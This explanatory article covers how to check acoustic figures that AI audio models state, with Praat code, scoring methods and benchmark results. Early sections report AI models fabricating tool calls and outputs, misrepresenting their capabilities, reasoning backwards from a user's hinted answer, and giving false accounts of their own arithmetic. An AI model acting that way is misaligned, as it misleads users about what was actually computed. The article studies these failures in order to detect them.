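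In another version of the cosine problem, the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, and the graph showed that Claude worked backwards from the hint, dividing 4 by 5 to give the cosine as 0.8. When the researchers changed the hint, Claude's steps changed to reach the new answer. In the square-root problem, Claude still found that the square root of 64 is 8 after they changed the hint.

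The cosine of 23423 is about 0.755 if the angle is in radians and about 0.921 if it is in degrees. A reader who knew roughly what to expect would therefore probably accept the figure of 0.8. Someone with a record of the calculation would know the units as well as the result.

A correct answer can also come with a false account of how it was produced. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude adds 36 and 59 to get 95, using one internal path to estimate the rough size of the sum and another to work out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had to find its own way of doing it. A model could likewise describe how Praat measures jitter whether or not Praat had run.

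This evidence has limits. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the published cases are successes. Even in those cases, the graphs can't rule out a calculation that the method misses. For example, Claude might have used the fact that cosines fall near 1 or −1 more often than near 0. The tests used a text model on arithmetic, so they show that a model can claim a calculation it didn't run, but not how often an audio model fabricates measurements. Ordinary readers can't use this method, because it requires access to the model's internals and, by Anthropic's estimate, a few hours of human work for a prompt of only tens of words.

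### How often models invented results in 2026

Since the o3 and Haiku findings, developers have begun to measure the problem directly. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test of 500 prompts that call for a tool the model doesn't have, such as requests to run code, read a file or query a database. The right response is to point out that the tool is missing.

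Mythos Preview misrepresented what it could do or had done in 15.2% of cases. Earlier models did so more often, at about 38% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 65% for Opus 4.5 and 74% for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5, so a newer version isn't necessarily less likely to do this.

The earlier models frequently wrote whole blocks that looked like a call to a shell or database and its result, so a log pasted into an answer doesn't prove that a computation was run. Mythos Preview more often wrote that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative.

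A second set of 500 prompts referred to attachments that weren't there or contained unfilled blanks. Mythos Preview handled 93.8% of these correctly, and the best earlier model, Sonnet 4.6, handled 80.8%. The same failure can happen with audio when an upload fails without warning and the user gets an analysis of a recording that never reached the model.

Anthropic ran these tests on its own models, and the description doesn't mention audio. But asking a model for "spectral analysis" when it has no analysis tool is close to the same test, and there is no obvious reason for models to do better when the missing tool is Praat. In June 2026 Anthropic described hallucination in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, which is encouraging, though it covers hallucination in general. A failure rate of 15% is still far too high to trust a claimed measurement when a log would show whether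 anything was measured.

### Having the quantity computed

A better request than "analyse the jitter" is a request for code that calls an instrument. Models write this kind of code well, and the value then comes from the instrument. Parselmouth, a free Python library that runs Praat's own code, needs only a few lines:

```
import hashlib, parselmouth
from parselmouth.praat import call

path = "vowel.wav"
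print(hashlib.sha256(open(path, "rb").read()).hexdigest())

sound = parselmouth.Sound(path)
print(sound.duration, sound.sampling_frequency, parselmouth.PRAAT_VERSION)

part = sound.extract_part(0.5, 2.5)
cycles = call(part, "To PointProcess (periodic, cc)", 75, 300)
print(call(cycles, "Get jitter (local)", 0, 0, 0.0001, 0.02, 1.3))
```

The script prints the file's hash, length and sampling rate, and the version of Praat. It then extracts the audio from 0.5 to 2.5 seconds, finds the vocal fold cycles and prints the local jitter. The numbers in the last two lines are analysis settings, which can change the result.

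Keeping the code, settings and raw output with the recording lets a second person repeat the measurement without the model, which is the main advantage of using a script. If the model has a Python tool, it can run the script itself, and the log check applies. If the user runs the script on their own computer, they don't have to trust a log. It also helps to tell the model to report a failed call as a failure and leave the value blank.

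It helps to read the code before relying on it, because a script can be real, run without errors and still measure nothing. For instance, it may fall back on a computer-generated test tone when it can't open the file, or someone may have typed the "result" into the print statement. The test tone may have been added for convenience during testing and never removed. A script can't compute the hash of a missing file, so it is a good idea to have it compute and print the hash first.

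### Audio models that call tools while reasoning

Some systems let a model call audio tools while it reasons about a sound. *Thinking with Sound* (Xiong, Cai and colleagues, 2025) added this ability to existing audio language models without further training. The prompt describes the tools and the format for calling them. At each step, the model either continues in words or calls a tool. If the tool changes the sound, for example by removing noise, the encoder converts the new version into vectors and the model continues from there. The models could take up to five steps and used 2.8 on average.

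The tools included pitch tracking, spectral analysis, noise removal and the separation of voices from other sounds. Xiong and colleagues recommend tools that do what audio language models are bad at, such as accurate numerical analysis, and that return data without descriptive text. Leaving out the text also makes the log easier to check, because a bare number is harder to confuse with the model's commentary.

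They tested the method on emotion recognition, where the model assigned one of seven labels, such as anger or neutral, to short lines of dialogue from a collection called MELD. They also made a harder set by adding noise, echo, and changes of pitch and speed to 1,000 clips. Without the tools, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored 47.65% on the ordinary clips and 12.36% on the damaged ones. With the tools, it scored 48.97% on the damaged clips and gained only 1.56 points on the ordinary ones.

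The recovery is large but hard to interpret. Guessing evenly among seven labels would score about 14%, so the 12.36% suggests that something besides poor audio perception went wrong, such as a strong bias towards one rare label. Nearly half of the lines in MELD are labelled "neutral". If the damaged clips have a similar mix, a system that always answered "neutral" would score about as well as the model with its tools.

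Xiong and colleagues also took the tools away one group at a time, which is more useful for assessing measurement claims. Accuracy on the damaged clips fell by 15.8 points without noise removal, but by 1.74 points without the analysis tools, which are the only ones that measure anything. Most of the benefit came from cleaner audio, and little from measurements. The study scored only the emotion labels, so its results can't show whether a model with a pitch tracker reports the pitch that the tracker returned.

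Their method also makes it harder to tell which recording a tool received, because each processed version of the sound replaces the one before it. If the model removes noise at the first step and measures jitter at the second, the value describes the cleaned copy, and the cleaning may have changed the small irregularities that jitter depends on. Such a system should log a hash of every version and state in its answer which version the tool measured.

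A simpler method is to run the instrument first and put its output in the prompt, as Chen and colleagues do with acoustic features for deepfake detection. The model then has no tool to call, and a reader can compare the instrument's output with the prompt.

In all these arrangements, the model still has to copy the result correctly. Parselmouth returns local jitter as a fraction, so 0.0112 means 1.12%. Writing "0.01%" would be wrong by a factor of about a hundred, and "1.12 ms" would be a different quantity. If Praat finds no usable cycles, the script prints "nan", for "not a number". If the report has a line for jitter, the model may fill in a typical value instead. Readers can easily spot both mistakes when the raw output is beside the answer, but it is almost impossible to find them without it.

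A log can also be correct when the measurement isn't useful. Praat would return a jitter value for all 21 minutes of Rosehill's recording, and the log could have the right hash and a value that matches the reply. But jitter should be measured on a steady vowel, and Rosehill was talking freely.

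## Recomputing a stated value from the recording

Anyone with the recording can check a stated value, even without a log, by measuring the same quantity and comparing the two figures. This tests whether the stated figure is right but doesn't show where it came from.

The second figure needs care as well. Rosehill (2026), in *Voice Sample*, lists acoustic values for the recording that he gave to Gemini, but not all of them are reliable enough to check Gemini's output against. They include a median F0 of 109.6 Hz, jitter of 2.713%, shimmer of 13.089% and the average frequencies of three formants. The F0 value is probably good. The jitter value is of little use for assessing his vocal folds, and the formants would imply a vocal tract about as long as an average woman's.

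A procedure for a single claim looks like this:

1. Write down what the claim states: the quantity, the version of it (mean or median, which kind of jitter), the unit and the stretch of the recording.
2. Choose the instrument and its settings, and note them.
3. Decide how large a difference will still count as agreement.
4. Measure, and look at the result against the waveform or spectrogram.
5. Record agreement, disagreement or "cannot be determined".

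The settings and the tolerance come before the measurement because someone who has already seen the result can often find settings that bring it closer to the stated figure. For adult speech, these are reasonable starting points in Praat:

| Quantity | Method | Settings to note | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median F0 | Autocorrelation | Pitch range, e.g. 75–500 Hz | Value halved, doubled or tripled |
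| Jitter, shimmer | Raw cross-correlation, on a steady vowel | Pitch range; limits on the length of a cycle | Mistimed or missed cycles |
| Harmonics-to-noise ratio | Same matching procedure as F0 | Pitch floor, e.g. 75 Hz | Room noise counted as breath |
| Formants | Linear predictive coding | Five formants below 5000 Hz (men) or 5500 Hz (women) | Two formants merged into one |

### Pitch and the search range

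Suppose a model states that a speaker's median F0 is 110 Hz. The setting that matters most is the range of pitches the program searches. He, Tang and Xian (2026), in *Acoustic and perceptual evidence relevant to sexual selection in human voice dimorphism*, used 75 to 500 Hz for 80 adults reading aloud, and Lin and colleagues used the same range to check audio language models. These lines continue the earlier Parselmouth script and find the median with three different ranges:

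```
for floor, ceiling in [(75, 500), (60, 300), (150, 500)]:
    pitch = part.to_pitch_ac(pitch_floor=floor, pitch_ceiling=ceiling)
    print(floor, ceiling, call(pitch, "Get quantile", 0, 0, 0.5, "Hertz"))
```

For a voice at 110 Hz, the first two ranges should give nearly the same answer. The third range excludes 110 Hz. If the second harmonic is strong, the waveform nearly repeats every 4.5 ms as well as every 9.1 ms, and the program may report 220 Hz. Otherwise it may find no voicing. A ceiling that is too low can make the program report half the true frequency. A voice at 200 Hz repeats every 5 ms, and so also every 10 ms. A program with a ceiling of 180 Hz can find only the later repeat, and reports 100 Hz.

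These errors can also happen when the range contains the right answer. Praat's *how to choose a pitch analysis method* describes a 200 Hz voice that is read as 100 Hz because background noise happens to make the match at 10 ms slightly better than the one at 5 ms. It also describes how a 150 Hz voice with its first formant at 450 Hz can be read as 450 Hz. Since 2023, Praat's preferred method for intonation has weakened the high frequencies before looking for repeats. This cut gross errors to less than a third on a test collection with separate electrical recordings of the vocal folds.

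Rosehill's table gives his F0 range as 74.9 to 499.9 Hz. Both extremes are probably tracking errors, because they almost exactly match the limits of a 75–500 Hz search, and a man with a bass or low baritone voice is unlikely to reach 499.9 Hz while chatting into his phone. A model that gave his range as 75 to 500 Hz would therefore match the table but be wrong about his voice. The median is much safer because a few bad frames barely change it, which is why He and colleagues used it.

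The right tolerance depends on the purpose, but one semitone, about 6%, is fairly generous for the median F0 of a clean recording. For 109.6 Hz, that means roughly 103 to 116 Hz. Requiring a match to the decimal would be too strict. Praat's *FAQ* on pitch explains that the same sound can give slightly different maximum pitches depending on which menu the user chooses, because the menus sample the pitch curve at different times.

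If the stated frequency is almost exactly half or twice the recomputed one, counting cycles on the waveform can show which is right. At 110 Hz, ten cycles take 91 ms. This kind of mismatch also mildly suggests that a program did run, since there is no particular reason for an invented figure to be off by exactly an octave.

### Jitter by hand

Jitter is harder to recompute because it depends on differences of a tenth of a millisecond or less. Take five consecutive cycles that last 9.0, 9.1, 9.05, 9.15 and 9.1 ms. The differences between neighbours are 0.1, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.05 ms, which average 0.075 ms. The mean period is 9.08 ms, so

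jitter = 0.075 / 9.08 = 0.0083, or 0.83%.

Suppose the program places the boundary between the fourth and fifth cycles 0.1 ms too late. The last two periods become 9.25 and 9.0 ms, the average difference doubles to 0.15 ms, and the jitter rises from below MDVP's threshold of 1.040% to well above it, at 1.65%. Real analysis therefore needs many more cycles. Two seconds of a steady vowel at 110 Hz contain about 220, and the same error would change their jitter by only about 0.02 percentage points.

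The rules for what counts as a cycle can also change the result. Praat's voice report derives its limits on period length from the pitch range. By Praat's formula, a range of 75 to 500 Hz admits periods between 1.6 and 16.7 ms. The earlier Parselmouth script sets the limits at 0.1 and 20 ms, so a creaky stretch with cycles of 18 ms could be counted by the script but excluded from the voice report. If too few usable cycles remain, Praat gives no value.

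Two respected programs can disagree by far more than this. Praat's *Voice 5. Comparison with other programs* describes tests on computer-generated vowels with known jitter. Praat and MDVP both measured 1% when the periods varied by 1%, and less than 0.01% when the periods were constant. But with 1% white noise added to the constant voice (a quite usual amount, according to the manual), Praat measured 0.02% and MDVP measured 0.6%.

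The gap comes from how the programs time a cycle. MDVP measures from one highest peak to the next, and a little noise can shift a peak. Praat matches the whole wave shape, which averages out much of the noise. Praat's manual is not a neutral source on this comparison, but it cites a 2005 paper by Deliyski, Shaw and Evans as confirming the numbers, and Deliyski is also its source for how MDVP works. A claim of "0.6% jitter" could therefore be correct for MDVP and thirty times too high for Praat. If the claim doesn't name the program, a reader who gets 0.02% from Praat can't fairly count that as a disagreement.

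Even one program, used consistently, gives unstable values on short clips of ordinary speech. Lin and colleagues used Praat to measure the two halves of each clip separately, using clean audiobook speech with only one speaker per clip. They calculated agreement on a scale where 1 means both halves rank the clips identically and 0 means no agreement. Agreement was 0.42 for jitter, 0.19 for shimmer and 0.54 for the harmonics-to-noise ratio. Some of the disagreement reflects real differences in the speech, because the speaker says different words in each half. Measurements of whole clips are more reliable, with estimated agreement of 0.60, 0.32 and 0.70.

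These figures limit what any check can show. Even perfectly accurate values for speakers' usual shimmer would be expected to correlate with Praat's values at no more than about 0.57, the square root of 0.32. For a single claim, measuring the first and second halves of the passage separately gives a practical tolerance. If the halves give 0.7% and 1.3%, the check can neither refute nor usefully confirm a stated value of 0.9%.

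Rosehill's table labels his jitter of 2.713% and shimmer of 13.089% "elevated", and attributes a harmonics-to-noise ratio of 9.6 dB to fatigue. Fatigue may have contributed, but so could intonation, consonants, echo and noise, because the recording was of free speech in an untreated room. The three decimal places show only that software printed the values. A fairer check would use a steady vowel, perhaps a drawn-out "er", and would apply only to a claim about that part of the recording.

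### From formants to height

Gemini gave Rosehill's height as 178 cm, citing "formant spacing." Estimating height from formants takes three steps, and his published formant averages (669, 1896 and 2873 Hz) are enough to do all three.

The first step is the spacing. In a uniform tube, the first three formants fall at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 times the spacing. *Spontaneous Voice Gender Imitation Abilities in Adult Speakers* describes the usual way to fit this pattern to real formants, a straight line through zero whose slope is the spacing:

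spacing = (0.5 × 669 + 1.5 × 1896 + 2.5 × 2873) / (0.5² + 1.5² + 2.5²) = 1184 Hz.

The second step is to calculate the length of the vocal tract from the formant spacing. With the speed of sound at 350 m/s (35,000 cm/s), a spacing of 1184 Hz gives 35,000 / (2 × 1184) = 14.8 cm. The same method gives 17.71 cm for average male formants and 14.95 cm for average female ones. Averaging the two gaps between his formants instead gives a spacing of 1102 Hz and a length of 15.9 cm, so the choice of formula alone changes the estimate by more than a centimetre.

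Neither result is plausible for a man with a bass or low baritone voice. One possible cause is a formant ceiling set too high. Praat's standard ceiling is 5500 Hz, which often merges the first two formants of a man's back vowel, according to its *FAQ* on formants. Praat then counts the next formant up as F2, which raises the averages. Averaging over 21 minutes of mixed speech may have made the error worse. He and colleagues took more care, measuring three vowels separately with five examples of each per speaker, using a 5000 Hz ceiling for men, and inspecting the formant tracks by eye.

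Even careful estimates of vocal tract length contain some error. Lammert and Narayanan (2015), in *On Short-Time Estimation of Vocal Tract Length from Formant Frequencies*, compared estimates from formants with magnetic resonance images of five speakers talking. Their improved method had a typical error of 1.28 cm on human speech. Among the young men in *Vocal Cues to Male Physical Formidability*, the standard deviation of estimated tract length was 0.85 cm. Averaging over many moments should reduce the error, but for a short clip it can be larger than the differences between men.

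The third step, from tract length to height, loses the most information. Across all adults, the voice predicts height because men are on average taller than women and have longer tracts, but within one sex the link is weak. The meta-analysis *Vocal indicators of body size in men and women* combined 39 samples from five continents and found that individual estimates of tract length explained at most 10% of the variation in height, while F0 explained less than 2%.

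The men in *Vocal Cues to Male Physical Formidability* averaged 176.6 cm in height, with a standard deviation of 7.0 cm. If heights follow a normal curve, someone who knew only that the speaker was one of these men could give a range of about ±13.7 cm around that average and be right 95% of the time. Using formants to explain 10% of the variation in height multiplies the standard deviation by √0.9, which narrows the range by only 0.7 cm on each side, to ±13.0 cm. For an estimate of 178 cm, the range is 165 to 191 cm.

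The published formants can't confirm or rule out the claim, so the verdict is "cannot be determined". Tract length explains 10% of the variation in height, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.32. In this sample, each extra centimetre of tract therefore predicts about 2.6 cm of extra height. A tract of 14.8 cm predicts a height of about 170 cm, with a range from 157 to 183 cm. This calculation is rough because the shortest tract in the sample was 15.6 cm, but 178 cm is within the range even though the formants are probably wrong.

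Some studies find a stronger link. *Obstructive Sleep Apnea in Women* cites one that found a correlation of −0.57 between men's height and the second formant of a single vowel, and another whose strongest correlations were −0.21. Even a correlation of −0.57 would leave a range of ±11 cm around the estimated height, and the highest of many correlations in one study is likely to overstate the method's accuracy. In 40 men, He and colleagues found correlations of −0.23 to −0.27 for formant spacing, depending on the vowel, with margins of error that included zero. Speakers can also change their formant spacing on purpose. In *Efficacy in deceptive vocal exaggeration of human body size*, both men and women lowered it when asked to sound larger.

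As Rosehill (2026) notes in *Key Findings*, the model's answer included a caveat that its height estimate was unreliable. That caveat is better supported than the estimate. A spacing, if the answer had included one, would have been better to check, because an instrument can measure spacing much more precisely than anyone can derive height from it.

### When there is no fair reference

Sometimes a recording can't provide a value to compare with the stated one, most clearly when speakers overlap. Lin and colleagues mixed pairs of clean recordings, so they had the separate voices to compare with, which someone with an ordinary recording of two people talking at once does not. When they ran the instruments on the mixtures, the jitter and shimmer values had no clear relation to those from the clean voice. They could still measure F0 when only one person was speaking, but in one example that left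 76 of 606 voiced frames.

Noise causes a similar problem. Praat may treat noisy speech as unvoiced, and its FAQ suggests lowering the voicing threshold from 0.50 to 0.25, at the risk of finding voicing that isn't there. Lin and colleagues knew the true signal-to-noise ratio only when they had added the noise themselves. In recordings of real meetings, they could measure only the difference between loud and quiet moments, and they did not score the models' signal-to-noise claims about those recordings.

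In a reverberant room, echoes of earlier cycles overlap with the current one. An instrument can still measure the sound that reached the microphone, and that measurement is a fair reference for claims about the recording, but not for claims about the speaker's larynx.

Traditional telephone lines carry only about 300 to 3400 Hz, which removes the fundamental of a 110 Hz voice and can remove the fourth formant. F0 can usually still be measured, because the remaining harmonics repeat together every 9.1 ms, but the result depends on the method. Praat's manual gives the extreme example of an artificial sound with nearly all its energy at 800 and 1000 Hz. The older, unfiltered method correctly finds a pitch of 200 Hz, while the newer one treats the sound as voiceless. Many mobile calls also pass through software that rebuilds the waveform from a compressed description, so small differences between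 cycles may come from that software.

A passage can also be too short, or have too little voicing. Only 50.8% of the frames in Rosehill's recording counted as voiced. Even in a phonetics laboratory, He and colleagues had to exclude two of their 82 speakers because Praat couldn't extract a reliable F0. Whispered speech has no F0 or jitter to find, because the vocal folds aren't vibrating. A stated jitter value for a whisper is wrong, provided someone has listened and confirmed that it is a whisper and not a quiet voice that the program missed.

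A result of "cannot be determined" leaves open whether the figure is true, but it does count against stating the figure without a caveat. If no instrument can reliably measure jitter from a noisy phone call, the file cannot support a model's unqualified figure of 1.3%.

### Agreement by luck

A model can do well on a single check using only the fact that the speaker is a man. If heights follow a normal curve, about half of the men in the sample above would be within 5 cm of 178 cm. Their F0 averaged 120.5 Hz with a standard deviation of 14.9 Hz, so a model that always output 120 Hz would be within 10 Hz for about half of them too.

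One agreement is therefore weak evidence that anything was measured. If a real measurement would match 95% of the time and a typical guess 50%, a match multiplies the odds in favour of measurement by 1.9. A narrower tolerance helps only if the instrument is good enough to justify it, and for jitter and shimmer it often isn't. An unusual voice helps more, because a typical guess is less likely to match it. The highest F0 in the sample was 167 Hz, and a correct answer there would be much harder to explain by guessing, since the model's usual answer of 120 Hz would have missed by 47 Hz.

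## Scoring a model's figures over many recordings

A guess at a typical value can match one recording, but not a varied set of them. To test whether a model can measure pitch at all, someone can collect 25 or more recordings of different voices, ask the model the same question about each, and measure each with an instrument. They can then compare the model's stated values with the measured ones using three tests.

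### Three tests for a column of figures

The easiest test is to count the distinct values the model gives. If it gives 120 Hz for all 40 speakers, it isn't measuring pitch, and no further calculation is needed. Lin and colleagues, whose AcoustiClaim benchmark uses all three tests, stop after this one if a set has fewer than five distinct values.

*Rank correlation* compares two orderings of the recordings from lowest to highest, one by the stated values and one by the measured values. It is 1 if the orders are the same, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Because only the order counts, a model's score doesn't drop if its values are consistently too high or in the wrong unit.

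The *error ratio* shows whether the figures are closer to the measurements than one typical value repeated for every recording:

error ratio = average of |stated − measured| ÷ average of |median − measured|

The median is the middle measured value. Guessing it for every recording gives the smallest average error any single number can, so that error serves as the *constant-guess floor*. If a model always states the same value, the ratio of its error to this floor can't be below 1.

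Suppose Praat measures the F0 of five speakers as 110, 120, 180, 200 and 210 Hz. The median is 180, and always stating it gives errors of 70, 60, 0, 20 and 30 Hz, which average 36. A model that always states 150 Hz has an average error of 42, so its ratio is 42/36 = 1.17. A model that states 130, 130, 190, 190 and 230 Hz has an average error of 14 and a ratio of 0.39. Here are both, with two more cases:

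| Stated values (Hz) | Distinct values | Rank correlation | Average error (Hz) | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 every time | 1 | none | 42 | 1.17 |
| 130, 130, 190, 190, 230 | 3 | 0.95 | 14 | 0.39 |
| 220, 240, 360, 400, 420 | 5 | 1.00 | 164 | 4.56 |
| 120, 120, 200, 200, 200 | 2 | 0.87 | 8 | 0.22 |

The model that outputs 220 to 420 Hz puts every voice exactly an octave too high, so halving its figures would correct them. Its error ratio is very poor, but it ranks all the voices correctly by pitch, which has only a 1 in 120 chance of happening by luck.

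The model that states only 120 and 200 Hz has the lowest error of the four. But if the two lowest voices belong to men and the other three to women, it may only have recognised each speaker's sex and stated a typical value. Within each sex, its error ratio is exactly 1. Scoring men and women separately is therefore worthwhile, and scoring several recordings of each person is better. To do that for many people at once, one can subtract each speaker's average from both columns before correlating them. This *within-speaker correlation* shows whether the figures follow changes in each person's voice or only differ between speakers.

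These lines of Python run all three tests:

```
from statistics import mean, median
from scipy.stats import spearmanr

measured = [110, 120, 180, 200, 210]
stated   = [130, 130, 190, 190, 230]

error = mean(abs(s - m) for s, m in zip(stated, measured))
floor = mean(abs(median(measured) - m) for m in measured)
print(len(set(stated)), spearmanr(stated, measured)[0], error / floor)
```

Five recordings are enough to show the arithmetic but not to judge a model. Lin and colleagues estimate that even with 25 recordings, figures unrelated to them would reach a rank correlation above 0.3 about 7% of the time.

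The scores also depend on which program measured the reference values. *TMASC* (2026), which presents a collection of transmasculine speech, reports a mean F0 of 150.7 Hz from Praat and 119.1 Hz from REAPER, another pitch tracker, for the same speakers. A model that matched REAPER perfectly would be wrong by more than 30 Hz on average if Praat were the reference. Praat's values ran up to 489 Hz, so some of them are probably tracking errors. *Can We Trust Machine Learning?* (2025) found significant differences between Praat and openSMILE, another speech-analysis program, on every feature it compared. Praat's average speech rate was 54 syllables a second, which is faster than anyone can speak. Badly cut audio may have caused the error.

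Such gaps affect rank correlation less than the error ratio, provided that both instruments rank the voices in the same order. That is doubtful for jitter and shimmer. *XPPG-PCA* (2025), a paper on rating the severity of speech disorders, notes that earlier work has repeatedly found both measures unreliable.

### Ten quantities and five models

For AcoustiClaim, published in September 2026, Lin and colleagues asked models for mean F0, the variation in F0, jitter, shimmer, harmonics-to-noise ratio, signal-to-noise ratio, speaking rate, the number of pauses, pauses per minute, and a measure of how much echo blurs the speech. They tested four open models (Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni, Granite-Speech and Audio Flamingo 3) and one closed model, Gemini 3.8 Flash.

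The models received five kinds of prompt: a request to describe the recording, a request for numbers, a list of the quantities with their units, a template to fill in, and a worked example. A program extracted the figures from the answers. Some of the recordings were artificial mixtures of two audiobook readers talking over each other, with added echo and noise. The others were real meetings, recorded by a microphone some distance from the speakers. The models received at most 10 seconds of each recording.

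Each combination of model, quantity, prompt and collection gives one set of figures to score. Of these sets, 207 had figures for at least 25 clips. Forty-nine of those had fewer than five distinct values, which left 158 to rank. Only eight of the 158 had a rank correlation above 0.3, and only three had an error ratio below 1.

All three that beat the floor came from Gemini 3.8 Flash stating mean F0 in the meetings. The best had a correlation of 0.63. Their error ratios were between 0.78 and 0.81, so Gemini's error was about a fifth smaller than that of a constant guess. This improvement is real, but too small to make Gemini a good way to measure mean F0.

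Gemini also passed 0.3 on the variation in F0 in meetings (0.35) and, barely, on mean F0 in the mixtures (0.31). The remaining three sets came from Qwen2.5-Omni on mean F0 (0.38) and from Audio Flamingo 3 on shimmer (0.32) and signal-to-noise ratio (0.30). Each of those three contains 6 to 13 distinct values and has an error ratio above 1, and its true correlation could easily be below 0.3. Fewer than one set would be expected to pass 0.3 by chance, so chance does not explain all eight, but the clear successes all involve the same model and the same quantity.

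The models failed in different ways. When the prompt contained a worked example, Granite returned the example's numbers. On the meetings, it returned the template unfilled, and only 11 of its 2,880 answers to the three kinds of prompt that named the quantities contained a number.

Gemini never defaulted to a single value. Its jitter figures changed from clip to clip, but in the meetings their correlation with Praat's was at most 0.14. Varying figures are therefore weak evidence that a model measured anything.

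### Whether the comparison is fair

A reference value can come from audio that the model never received. Lin and colleagues therefore sort their references into four classes:

| Class | Source of the reference value | Quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The same audio that the model hears | Echo; in meetings, the voice quantities and speaking rate as well |
| Measurable | The level of noise that the team added | Signal-to-noise ratio in mixtures |
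| Stem-only | The clean speech before mixing | Jitter, shimmer, harmonics-to-noise ratio, speaking rate and pauses in mixtures |
| Masked | The parts of the mixture where the voices don't overlap | Mean F0 and its variation in mixtures |

A low score on a stem-only quantity is weak evidence against a model, because measuring instruments also fail when voices overlap. Echo is a fairer test, because a program can compute the reference exactly from the audio the model receives. The highest correlation on echo among the five models was 0.19.

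The meeting clips are also a fairer test than the mixtures. Voices overlap for at least half the clip in only 2.7% of the meeting clips, compared with 99.1% of the mixtures, and the instrument measures the same recording that the model receives. The models did little better on the meetings, except on F0.

The results have other limits. The team chose the 0.3 threshold itself. In a check of 240 answers, the program that extracted the figures was almost always right about the ones it found, but its recall was only 0.763, so it may have missed a few successes. That check left out Gemini, which produced most of the successes. Gemini ran at its lowest thinking setting and might do better with more reasoning.

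### Pitch in hertz and as a note

Pitch is the only quantity on which a general model clearly beat the floor. Liessens Dujardin, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested it more closely in *PitchBench*, with 28 tasks ranging from naming a single note to following one voice in a Bach chorale. They synthesised the notes, so they knew the correct pitches in advance. A system built on a conventional pitch tracker averaged 73.2%, and one built on a neural network for transcribing music averaged 75.2%. The best of five audio language models, Qwen-3.5 Omni Plus, averaged 53.9%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 19.8%.

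On single notes, Qwen-3.5 Omni Plus was right 91.6% of the time, close to the conventional system's 95.8%. Gemini 3 Flash was right 6.0% of the time. When it had to answer in hertz, 78% of its answers within the tested range were closest to 440 Hz, the A that orchestras tune to. A test using only that note would have made it look accurate. The rest of its answers varied, so counting distinct values might not expose the problem, but the error ratio should.

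Over 16 tasks, Qwen-3.5 Omni Plus averaged 74.0% when it answered with note names such as F♯4 but only 33.8% when it answered in hertz. Converting between the two is simple, since a note n semitones above A4 has a frequency of 440 × 2^(n/12) Hz. Part of the gap may come from stricter scoring, because most answers in hertz had to be within 1%, while a note name allows an error of half a semitone, or about 3%. But the model often seems to get the pitch from the audio and then write the wrong number for it. A wrong figure in hertz therefore doesn't show that a model can't detect pitch, so it is worth asking for the nearest note as well.

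Multiple choice can make a model look better than it is. On 42 notes, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the correct pitch 7.1% of the time without options and 58.7% of the time when choosing from five. It probably has some information about pitch, but much less than is needed to state a frequency.

Accuracy also depended on background noise and note length. Qwen-3.5 Omni Plus fell from 90.5% to 26.2% with background white noise, to 19.0% with crowd noise, and to 4.8% on 50 ms notes. Audio Flamingo Next was right on 59.5% of four-second notes but only 19.0% of one-second notes and 28.6% of fifteen-second notes. Its training data includes a large collection of four-second notes, so its best score may reflect familiarity with such notes more than a general ability to identify pitch. All the notes were synthesised, and the pitch of a speaking voice keeps changing, so these percentages don't apply directly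 to speech.

### Whether the signal is lost or unused

When a model gets a quantity wrong, its encoder may have dropped the information, or the information may have reached the language model without affecting the answer. The first explanation seemed plausible for jitter, because a decoder that receives one vector for every nine cycles of the voice doesn't receive separate cycles to compare.

Lin and colleagues trained their own system, which uses even coarser input. A frozen speech encoder, WavLM, gives the language model one vector for every 160 ms of sound, or about 18 cycles of a voice at 110 Hz. Yet on clean clips, the system's jitter values had a rank correlation of 0.81 with Praat's and an error ratio of 0.71. Coarse input therefore doesn't rule out reading jitter from the audio, since the input only needs to summarize how irregular the cycles were.

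The 0.81 correlation is less impressive than it looks. Praat's jitter values are unstable on short clips, so even a perfect measure of each speaker's usual jitter should correlate with them at no more than about 0.77. This system was trained on Praat's values, so it could have exceeded that limit by learning to predict Praat's output for a particular clip, including the effects of particular words and perhaps Praat's mistakes. The clips also came from only five speakers, so some of the correlation comes from telling five voices apart. Within speakers, the correlation was 0.65, below the limit but still far above that of any of the five general models.

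A linear formula fitted to the same encoder's output also reached 0.81, so the information was available before the language model processed that output.

That may not be true of other encoders. WavLM works from the waveform, while many audio language models use encoders derived from Whisper, a speech recogniser that works from a spectrogram. Li and colleagues examined two models of this kind for their study of pain in the voice. They recovered pitch and loudness from the early layers, but recovered voice quality poorly at every layer. Their voice-quality measures cover breathiness and changes in the harmonics-to-noise ratio but not jitter, so it is still unknown whether these encoders preserve jitter.

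For simpler properties, information often gets through the encoder, but the model doesn't use it. SonicBench (Sun and colleagues, January 2026) has 2,400 two-option questions about 12 physical properties of sound, such as whether a note is high or low, or which of two clips is louder. The differences were meant to be obvious to people, and three listeners averaged 91% on a sample of 240 questions. The best of 36 systems, Qwen3-Omni, scored 72%, and about half of the systems scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

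Listeners did better when comparing two clips than when judging one, but the models did not. Sun and colleagues tested three models with and without reasoning before answering, and reasoning helped only one. In one example they give, a model answered a question about echo correctly without reasoning, but with reasoning it wrote a false description of the sound and chose the wrong clip.

They then took the encoders from eight of the models, kept them fixed, and trained a small classifier on the output of each. Each classifier learned from half of the questions on each task and answered the other half. The classifiers beat the full models in six cases, tied with Qwen2.5-Omni at 65%, and lost to Qwen3-Omni, 64% to 72%. Some of the gaps were wide. With the encoder of Step-Audio 2 mini, the classifier was right 92% of the time on whether a single clip was high or low in pitch, compared with 57%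 for the full model, and 100% of the time on reverberation, compared with 52%.

This comparison favours the classifiers, because each had 50 labelled examples of its task and the full models had none. The classifiers also chose between only two answers, which is much easier than stating a value in hertz. But training can't help a classifier find information that isn't in its input, so the encoders must have kept at least a rough version of these properties.

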